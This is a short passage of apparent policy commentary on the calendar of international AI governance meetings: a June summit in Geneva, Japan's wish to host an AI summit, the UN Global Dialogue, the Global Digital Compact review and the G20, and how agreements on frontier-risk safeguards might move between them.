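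Switzerland's theme for the June summit is too general to show whether frontier risks will return to the main text. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the General Assembly that Japan also wants to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity".

The Geneva summit begins about seven weeks after the Global Dialogue ends. Governments could therefore agree on broad aims at the Dialogue in New York and ask a smaller group to work on safeguards in Geneva, although nobody has announced such a plan. The UN's review of the Global Digital Compact is due to begin in September, and G20 leaders usually meet towards the end of the year. At the G20, Britain could then present any common understandings that UN members had reached to the governments that host most of the developers.
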